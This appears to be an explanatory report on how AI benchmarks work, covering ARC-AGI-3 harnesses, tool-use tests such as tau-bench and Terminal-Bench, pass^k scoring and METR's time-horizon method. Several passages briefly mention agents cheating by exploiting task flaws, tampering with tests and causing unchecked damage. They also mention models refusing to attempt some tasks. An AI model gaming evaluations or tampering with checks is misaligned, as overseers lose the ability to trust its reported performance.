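ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. The adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter. That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the adapter's benefit probably came from how it handled the long record of the game.

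The newest Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results the foundation released on 4 December. The last column of the table gives the highest score ARC Prize lists for each model. The adapter produced these scores for the OpenAI and Google models, and almost certainly for Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard harness | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
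| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The choice of harness changes which company comes first and can also distort comparisons over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

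### Missing ability or missing memory?

ARC Prize argues for a bare harness on the grounds that a truly general intelligence should cope with a new task without special help. It had good reason to distrust such help, because engineers who have seen some of the games can build in strategies that suit those games and are useless elsewhere. For example, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

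But the settings that OpenAI switched on only let a model remember what it was thinking a moment ago, as every human tester could, and contain no strategies. OpenAI seems to be right on this point, and a low Standard score is weak evidence that a model cannot learn an unfamiliar game. The Standard harness does usefully measure how well a model picks out and writes down what it will need later. The gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon suggests that models differ a lot in this skill.

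Memory was only part of the problem. Even with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38% on the easier public games, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. Astra later solved nearly everything with the same kind of help, so the model itself must have improved too.

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it doesn't seem to have relied on brute force. In the Standard runs, where its notes are visible, it invented a shorthand for each game. For a game with extending arms, it listed the coordinates of each control and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Frontier models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game, although ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it won.

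It is harder to know how new the games were to Astra. The format had been public for more than five months, and developers could have trained models on large numbers of imitations, as ARC Prize believes happened with the grid puzzles. There is no direct evidence that Astra was trained this way, but the scores alone can't rule it out.

A system prepared for this one benchmark can score far higher than a general-purpose model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system, built on a shrunken open-source model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's own competition using a single graphics card. The system tests guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and saves the confirmed rules to files. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a general-purpose model without such preparation, scored 5.8% on ARC Prize's leaderboard in October.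 The models and the hidden games differ, so only part of the gap comes from preparation.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. Astra is also efficient only in how few moves it uses. Its adapter run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

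ARC-AGI-3 still separates models below the top. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2, but ARC Prize lists them at 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. To test the strongest models, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

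## How is the use of tools tested?

Tests of tool use give a model software that people work with, such as a shop's order system, a search engine, a command line or a whole desktop. The easiest tests check a single tool call. In the hardest, an agent works through hundreds of steps on a task that would take a skilled person an hour or more.

### Writing one correct call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether a model can write a correct tool call. The model receives a request and a description of one or more functions, the pieces of software that tool calls run. For example, a function named `get_forecast` might need a city, given as text, and a number of days, given as a whole number. If the user wants a three-day forecast for Oslo, the model should write `get_forecast(city="Oslo", days=3)`. In harder questions, the model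 must choose among several functions or write several calls at once. In some questions, no function fits the request, and the model should make no call.

Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that function calling had no standard test, partly because it is hard to tell whether a call is valid. Comparing the text directly would reject many correct calls, since the same call can list its arguments in a different order. The BFCL checker therefore breaks each call into its function name, arguments and values, and compares this structure with a reference.

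*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), which uses BFCL to test its agents, describes the check as tolerant of order and formatting but strict about types. The forecast call would pass with the days before the city, but would fail with `days="3"`, because a 3 in quotation marks is text. This check doesn't require running the tool, so it works for thousands of functions. For some questions, BFCL runs the call and checks the result instead.

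By 2025 the top models did very well on one-shot questions but had trouble when they had to remember earlier information or manage a long conversation. Most real jobs need many tool calls, each depending on the results of earlier ones, so a high score on single calls is weak evidence that an agent can finish a job.

### A customer, a shop and its rules

*τ-bench* (tau-bench), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), tests an agent as a customer service representative. They developed the test at Sierra, a company that builds such agents for businesses. The agent receives a policy document and tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model, originally GPT-4, plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. The simulated customer sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls, and words its messages differently in each run.

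The retail part has 115 tasks, set in a shop with 500 customers and 1,000 orders. In one task the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. A successful agent would work roughly like this:

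1. It gets her name and postcode and uses them to look up her customer number.
2. It retrieves her order and finds that the bottle cost $54.04.
3. It looks up the available pet beds and office chairs, finds the cheapest of each and works out that exchanging both would save $41.64.
4. It explains that she can have either the return or the exchange, and gives her both amounts.
5. When she chooses the return, it describes what it is about to do and waits for her to confirm.
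6. It calls the return tool with the order number, the bottle's item number and her credit card as the refund method.

When the conversation ends, the checker compares the shop's database with the one that the correct return would have produced. It also searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

$$r = r_{\text{action}}\times r_{\text{output}}$$

where each factor is 1 if that check succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that returns the bottle but never mentions the $41.64 gets nothing.

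This method works only if each task has exactly one right outcome. If Mei had no preference between the return and the exchange, two agents could both act correctly and leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 model, looked at the tasks where it rarely or never succeeded, and rewrote ambiguous instructions.

The simulated customer cost about $0.23 per task in 2024, but it makes mistakes. In one run it approved a lamp that the agent recommended without checking whether the lamp had the required features. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers are careless too. That seems fair, but a score still depends partly on which model plays the customer. In a sample of 115 runs with GPT-4o, Yao and colleagues blamed four of the 40 failures on the customer's instructions and the other 36 on the agent. More than half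 of those 36 involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information for the customer.

When the policy document was removed, GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61% to 57%, so it had been relying mostly on common sense. On the airline tasks, which have complicated rules about baggage, refunds and ticket types, the rate fell from 33% to 11%. The airline tasks are therefore a much better test of whether an agent follows rules it has just read.

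A Princeton University group runs the airline tasks independently. It dropped 24 of the 50 because the tasks or their grading had faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists a top score of 83.1% on the remaining 26.

In March 2026 Sierra added a harder setting, a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. Some of the tools are described only in those documents, so the agent has to read about a tool before it can use it. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* reports that GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, completed about 25% of the tasks. When Sierra gave models exactly the documents they needed, the best result was still 40%, so finding the right documents was not the main difficulty.

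Sierra also tests agents by voice, with accents, background noise and callers who interrupt. According to Sierra's *τ-voice*, the best voice agent completed 30% of the tasks in August 2025 and 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best text models.

*τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark in the family, tests how well a coding agent can build a customer service agent. The coding agent receives a company's records, its existing code and a client with requirements, and simulated customers then test the agent it builds. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, built agents that passed 23.9% of the conversations. A reference version built by experts passed 82.2%, so most of the tasks can be done with the materials provided.

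### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A model's output varies from run to run, so evaluators often repeat each task. They can calculate two scores from the results. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all *k* succeed. When *k* is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimates for that task are

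$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here $\binom{n}{k}$, also written C(n,k), is the number of different groups of *k* runs that can be picked from *n*. The formula for pass^k gives the share of those groups that contain only successes. With six successes in eight runs, for example, there are 70 groups of four, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. But pass@4 is 100%, because with only two failures, every group of four includes a success. The evaluator then averages the results over all tasks.

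The three invented agents below all succeed in 75% of their runs.

| Agent | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Always solves three tasks out of four, never the fourth | 75% | 75% |
| Always solves one of two tasks, solves the other half the time | 97% | 53% |
| Solves every task three times out of four | 99.6% | 32% |

For the agent in the middle row, the always-solved task contributes 1 and the other contributes (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, which averages to about 53%.

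Pass@k makes sense when a wrong attempt does little harm and someone can recognise a correct one. A mathematician with a proof checker can run a model 100 times and keep the one proof that works. An agent that works on a bank account or a folder of files usually gets one try, and running it again won't restore a file it deleted.

The average still estimates how many customers an agent would serve correctly, but it doesn't show whether the failures are predictable. A company could deploy the agent in the top row safely by sending one type of request to human staff. The agent in the bottom row could complete a request in testing and then fail the same request on a real account.

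In 2024, GPT-4o solved more than 60% of τ-bench's shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the rate of success in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. Newer models are still inconsistent. *E-Bench* (2026), which requires exact changes in product software and gives no partial credit, ran each task three times. Kimi K3 solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once but only 58.8% all three times, so it solved about 29% of them in some runs but not others. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 83.0% and 57.6%.

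More accurate agents are not always more consistent. Princeton HAL scores how similar an agent's outcomes are across repeated runs, from 0 to 1. One agent with 78.5% accuracy scored only 0.50, while another with 32.1% accuracy scored 0.69, mostly because it kept failing the same tasks.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) points out that most tool-use benchmarks report only single-run success. It adds that τ-bench's repeated runs don't cover reworded requests or tools that fail. Princeton HAL does test for such disturbances, and 12 of its 13 agents scored above 0.9 out of 1 for coping with them. Artificial Analysis mostly reports average success, but it scores one test, a set of 80 data-analysis tasks, by pass^5.

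### Many applications at once

A τ-bench agent has about 15 tools, all from one company, while office work involves many programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard that lets a program, called an MCP server, describe its tools to a model and receive the model's calls.

*MCP-Atlas* (2026) has 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools from 36 real MCP servers. Each task also offers tools that look useful but aren't needed, because earlier work found that models often fail to find the right tool. A language model then checks whether the final answer contains the facts the task's author listed.

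By October 2026 the best models had nearly saturated MCP-Atlas. Scale Labs lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

*The Tool Decathlon* (2025), or Toolathlon, covers 32 applications and 604 tools. Each task has its own script that checks the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score in October 2025, at 38.6%, but that result is too old to be a good guide to current models.

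In both cases an agent can get full marks despite doing some damage on the way, as long as the checker doesn't test for it. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, does test for it. Its tasks run in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives, which are conditions the agent must make true, and guardrails, which are conditions that are true at the start and must stay true. An objective might be that one customer's invoice has a new due date, and a guardrail that everyone else's invoices are unchanged.

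Artificial Analysis runs 657 of these tasks that Zapier keeps private. A task's score is the percentage of objectives the agent completes, but breaking a single guardrail reduces it to zero. This rule seems sensible for agents that act on accounts, because doing nothing is usually less of a problem than emailing the wrong customer.

### Searching the open web

GAIA and BrowseComp test whether an agent can find information. GAIA, which researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and elsewhere released in 2023, contains questions that each have one short answer, such as a name or a number. To find it, the agent may have to combine several web pages, read an attached file and do a calculation. A program compares the agent's answer with the reference answer.

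In 2025, OpenAI built BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Each question writer starts with a fact and describes it through several obscure conditions. A made-up example might ask for a 1990s novel whose author once kept a lighthouse and whose translator later became a mayor. Confirming the right title takes a few minutes, but finding it could mean looking into thousands of books. As in Humanity's Last Exam, a language model judges whether the response matches the correct answer.

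The web, unlike a simulated shop, changes between runs. Pages disappear, and somebody may post the answers. Scores from different years are therefore hard to compare, even if the questions are the same.

### Working at the command line

A command line, or terminal, lets a user control a computer by typing commands instead of clicking. An agent using one can do nearly anything the computer can do. Researchers at Stanford University and the nonprofit Laude Institute lead the development of Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of how well agents work in a terminal. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes the four parts of each task: a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off computer system for the agent to work in), a set of tests, and a reference solution, which shows that the task can be done.

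Terminal-Bench's tasks began with programming and system administration but have since become more varied. In version 3.0, released in July 2026, the agent may have to produce a mathematical proof, a music score or a design for a machine part. When the agent finishes, the harness copies its output into a second container and runs the tests there. This prevents the agent from tampering with the tests and lets the evaluators regrade old work if they later correct a test. The agent can use the internet but is told not to look up solutions.

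Terminal-Bench scores depend heavily on the version used. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0. Version 2.1 is now nearly saturated. In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, an independent run that used the same harness for every model, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.3% as of October 2026.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 came out a month after 3.0 and kept 66 of its 74 tasks. The eight removed tasks included two that every recent model solved in all five runs, two that models refused to attempt and two whose solutions had become public. Version 4.0 also raised the time limit to eight hours, and leading models rarely ran out of time with that limit. The developers now change the first digit of the version number when every model needs a fresh run, and the second when regrading the old runs is enough.

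Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* ranks Opus 5.5 first at 64.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second at 61.8%, each with a margin of about three points. GPT-6 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol tie at 58.2%, but Astra's run cost about $3,300 and Sol's about $600. An agent named Copilot Fusion leads version 4.1 with 71.2%, according to the list of other benchmarks in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Snorkel AI is a data company that supports both benchmarks.

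Artificial Analysis runs version 4.0 itself. It uses one simple harness for all models, gives each task three attempts of up to 500 steps, and counts an attempt as successful only if every test passes.

### Using a whole desktop

Much software has no command line or MCP server, and people use it by looking at the screen. OSWorld gives an agent the same view. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that in the original OSWorld, the agent starts from a saved desktop with certain files and programs open. It receives screenshots and responds with mouse movements, clicks and key presses. At the end, a script inspects the computer's state.

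OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes, and agents now complete most of them. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which copies results checked by the OSWorld team, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best specialised agent at 90.2%.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must file an expense claim on an old-fashioned company website. It has to follow a PDF guide, pick the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through an email inbox and a bank account, and find missing employee details in an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives and changes the task. The documents also contain a contradiction that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to stop and ask a simulated user, who answers using only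 a fixed set of facts.

The evaluators run their own copies of the email, bank and expense websites. A real bank's website might change its layout or block the agent, and the evaluators could not reset it to the same starting point for the next model.

The checker inspects an average of 27 points in the final state of each task. The strict score counts only tasks where every point is right, while the partial score gives credit for each correct point. Claude Opus 4.8 got a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of tasks. Some gap is unavoidable with so many points to check. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each of 27 points right would complete only about a quarter of tasks.

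The agents could handle the individual clicks. They failed more often because they forgot a condition, missed a message that arrived halfway through, or guessed when they should have asked the user. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own mistakes. Scale Labs has a separate test, HiL-Bench, for recognising missing information and asking about it. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%.

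Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly. Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark, lists Claude Opus 5 first, with a strict score of 44.3% and a partial score of 77.7%. But it also lists a strict score of 31.4% for the same model at the same setting. Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, warns that the June and August releases of the benchmark differ in both tasks and grading, which may explain the gap.

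Developers often publish the partial score. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which Steel.dev says is a partial score on a subset of the tasks. Readers would be badly misled if they took it to mean that Astra completes nearly three-quarters of such tasks.

### How each kind of check goes wrong

| Check | Example | What it may wrongly pass | What it may wrongly fail |
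|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | BFCL, GAIA | A lucky guess | A valid answer that the author did not foresee |
| Final state | τ-bench, AutomationBench | Rule-breaking or damage that leaves no trace in what the checker inspects | A good outcome in an unexpected form |
| Hidden tests | Terminal-Bench | Work that satisfies the tests but not the instruction | Work that lacks a detail the instruction never mentioned |
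| Model as judge | MCP-Atlas, parts of OSWorld 2.0 | Convincing work with an error in it | Correct work that the judge misreads |

An agent can't easily pass a final-state check by falsely claiming that it has issued a refund, because the claim does not change the database. But the check cannot show what steps the agent took. In the Mei Davis task, an agent that returned the bottle without waiting for her to confirm would break the shop's policy and still get the point. The check is weakest when the agent should refuse a request, because the correct database is then the unchanged one, and an agent that does nothing may pass.

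Whoever writes a hidden test has to put every requirement into code. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a checker that looked only at the stops would also accept a driving route. Tests also sometimes reject correct solutions. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench developers revised about 20 tasks, correcting instructions, starting conditions and tests. Faulty tasks affect all these benchmarks to some extent.

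Some tasks, such as writing a polite email or editing a photograph, have no single right result, so they are hard to score without a judge. Evaluators try to ask the judge narrow questions. OSWorld 2.0 uses yes-or-no checklists and accepts a judging prompt only after testing it on correct results and similar-looking wrong ones. Model judgements make up 11.5% of its total score and at most half of the score for any one task.

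An AI judge may also favour work by its own model family. For its benchmark of long business projects, Artificial Analysis uses judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and assigns each check to the same judge every time. This should reduce favouritism in the overall ranking, but the three models can still make the same grading mistakes. People would need to grade some of the same work to detect them.

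## How do evaluators measure how long a task a model can complete?

The nonprofit METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, because a percentage score on a benchmark such as Terminal-Bench doesn't show how long a task a model can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed more than half the time on tasks that take a skilled person less than two hours, and less than half the time on longer ones.

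METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and its chart of horizons against release dates soon became famous. Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that the *New York Times* compared the chart to Moore's law, the repeated doubling of the number of transistors on a chip over several decades. The chart also helped win support for slowing AI development.

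### Timing the people

Version 1.1 of METR's test, which came out in January 2026, has 228 tasks from three collections. The easiest collection has 66 short software tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. Understanding AI gives the example of a factual question about a programming language's syntax. Another 157 tasks come from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The last five, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems in which the solver tries to improve a result as much as possible. One of the suite's harder problems is to speed up a backtesting tool, which tries out trading strategies on past data. METR keeps about 85% of the tasks private.

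METR pays professionals in these fields to attempt the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

About four people typically attempt each task. METR ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times). If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which every doubling is an equal step, and one very slow person affects it less than they would affect the ordinary average.

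METR has no usable human completion time for 29% of the tasks, often because nobody tried the task or nobody succeeded. For these tasks, it uses an estimate by someone with the relevant expertise.

### Running the model

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how staff test a new model. They first use a small development set of tasks for elicitation, which means finding the harness and settings that let the model perform at its best. They might try the model in a simple harness of their own and in its developer's coding product, and fix failures unrelated to ability, such as a misread tool format. Because they keep the main test set separate, they can't tune the harness to the tasks used for the final measurement.

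They then start six independent runs of every task in the test set, each with a limit on time and tokens. (A METR research note from March 2026 gives eight as the typical number.) The roughly 1,000 runs take about a day in theory, but the software breaks down, some tasks need repair and the results need checking, so the whole process takes at least one or two weeks.

Much of the checking is for cheating, in which an agent raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of solving it. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff look for others by hand. Several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary. These decisions can greatly change the result, and METR got three conflicting estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

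### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR scores each run as a pass or a failure. It then fits a curve that gives the probability of success on a task that takes people a time *t*:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the slope, which determines how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and that probability is one half.

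Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the bracket equals 2 and the exponent is −1.2. The predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + *e*^−1.2), or about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the bracket equals −2 and the predicted success rate is about 23%.

The 80% horizon, which METR also reports, is the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. Solving the equation for *t* gives

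$$t_{80}=h\times 2^{-(\ln 4)/\beta}$$

or about 24 minutes in this example. The invented values are close to real ones. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post, quotes METR's report on GPT-5, which put the 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon at 25 minutes. Someone who needs a model to succeed four times out of five should therefore plan around a much smaller number than the headline.

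On the same invented curve, the 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

A program fits the curve by searching for the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Many tasks resemble each other, so METR groups them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, instead of 16 times.

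METR also calculates a range for each horizon. It repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and runs from its data, refits the curve to each one and measures how much the horizon varies. The ranges are wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from just under 3 hours to more than 12.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are by how long they take humans, though many people think it means how long an AI agent can work on its own. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they can write code in one go and have less to look up.

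A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If every run were independent, the fitted curves would predict that all runs of a given model on a given task end the same way in about 60% of cases, but this happened in 83%. Running the agent again after a failure will therefore help less often than a 50% success rate suggests.

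METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't show that AI can do every worker's day of work. METR's testers come to each task without background knowledge, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who knows the project well might finish much sooner. The tasks also come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, which would mean minutes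 in some kinds of work and weeks in others.

### The trend from 2019 to early 2026

In March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown about 3.3 times a year. It also found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date.

Version 1.1 replaced the original 170 tasks with 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved the test to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. This move changed the results much less than the new tasks did.

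| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 (January 2026) | Range for version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5 min | 3.5 min | 2 to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

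Two time horizons are comparable only if they come from the same version of the test. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55% between August 2025 and January 2026, although the model itself didn't change.

The new tasks also made recent progress look faster, because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it remained at 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. Some news reports say the original chart showed a doubling every four months, which is probably the figure for the years since 2023.

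### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, the best models were solving most of the longest tasks METR had. A METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that 19 of the software engineering tasks were estimated to take more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The staff member no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

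When a model completes nearly every task, evaluators can't observe the task length at which its success rate falls to one half, so the horizon depends on extrapolating the fitted curve beyond the longest task. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR noted on the page that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite", and it added no more models for about six months.

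METR published a new set of tasks, TH2, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

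A working week is about 40 hours. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months from GPT-5's original figure, Astra, released 13 months later, would have reached only a little over eight hours. Starting from the higher version 1.1 figure gives about 13 hours. The tasks have changed again since then, but that alone is hard to credit for such a large gap, so progress has very probably been faster than the original trend.

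METR now estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months. At a doubling time of 4.9 months, the horizon multiplies by about 5.5 in a year, compared with ten at 3.6 months and more than 50 at 2.1 months, so projections a year or two ahead vary widely across the interval. Even 4.9 months is shorter than the seven-month doubling time in the original paper.

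### Few tasks and rough human times

The long tasks matter most for measuring new models, but their human completion times are the least reliable. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the other 26. Faisal reports that most human times for the TH2 tasks are also estimates. Evaluators rely on estimates because hiring several experts for a week each is expensive, and some of them will fail the task, which leaves no completion time to record.

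In a March 2026 note, METR measured how rough these task lengths are. About 80% of individual attempts took a time within a factor of three of the task's true length, judged by the average time of successful attempts. For estimates made without timing anyone, the factor was four. With data this noisy, the tasks that appear longest are often shorter than estimated, which probably makes the measured horizons of the strongest models too long.

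METR's average also errs in the opposite direction because it leaves out people who failed, many of whom would have needed more time than those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The same analysis found that the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 up or down if METR's testers were systematically faster or slower than they should be by about as much as one person typically differs from another.

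The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of this reanalysis. If all human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor too, but the time it takes for horizons to double stays the same.

This protection fails if the error grows with the length of the task. Suppose the estimates are accurate for one-hour tasks but double the true time for 40-hour tasks. The error would then add an extra doubling to the newest models' time horizons, equal to 3.6 months of progress at the current rate. ErnestScribbler could not test the related possibility that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data. Since most TH2 times are estimates, the doubling time of 3.6 months deserves less trust than the older ones.

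The small number of tasks also makes the estimates less reliable. METR says in its note that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, counted 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so one or two more successes could raise a model's measured horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which developers deliberately train their models to do.

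METR's private tasks make it harder for a model to memorise solutions, but a developer can still train on similar work. This training makes the model better at those tasks, so the horizon reflects a real improvement. But it becomes a poorer guide to other kinds of work, and a developer that trains for different skills may look further behind than it is.

### One model, several horizons

The measured horizon also depends on how the curve is fitted. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program mistakenly used regularisation, a penalty on large values of the slope *β*, which made every curve too flat. This tended to shorten the 50% horizon for weak models and lengthened it for strong ones. When METR removed the penalty, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

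After this correction, METR's note tried other reasonable methods on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 h |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Use the same slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in the human times | about 7 h 40 min |
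| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |

Counting a model's failures on tasks of a few minutes as successes reduces its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. This happens because the formula predicts almost perfect results on very easy tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. The program can account for these failures only by flattening the whole curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve stays high for longer and then drops steeply, so the 80% horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon gets shorter.

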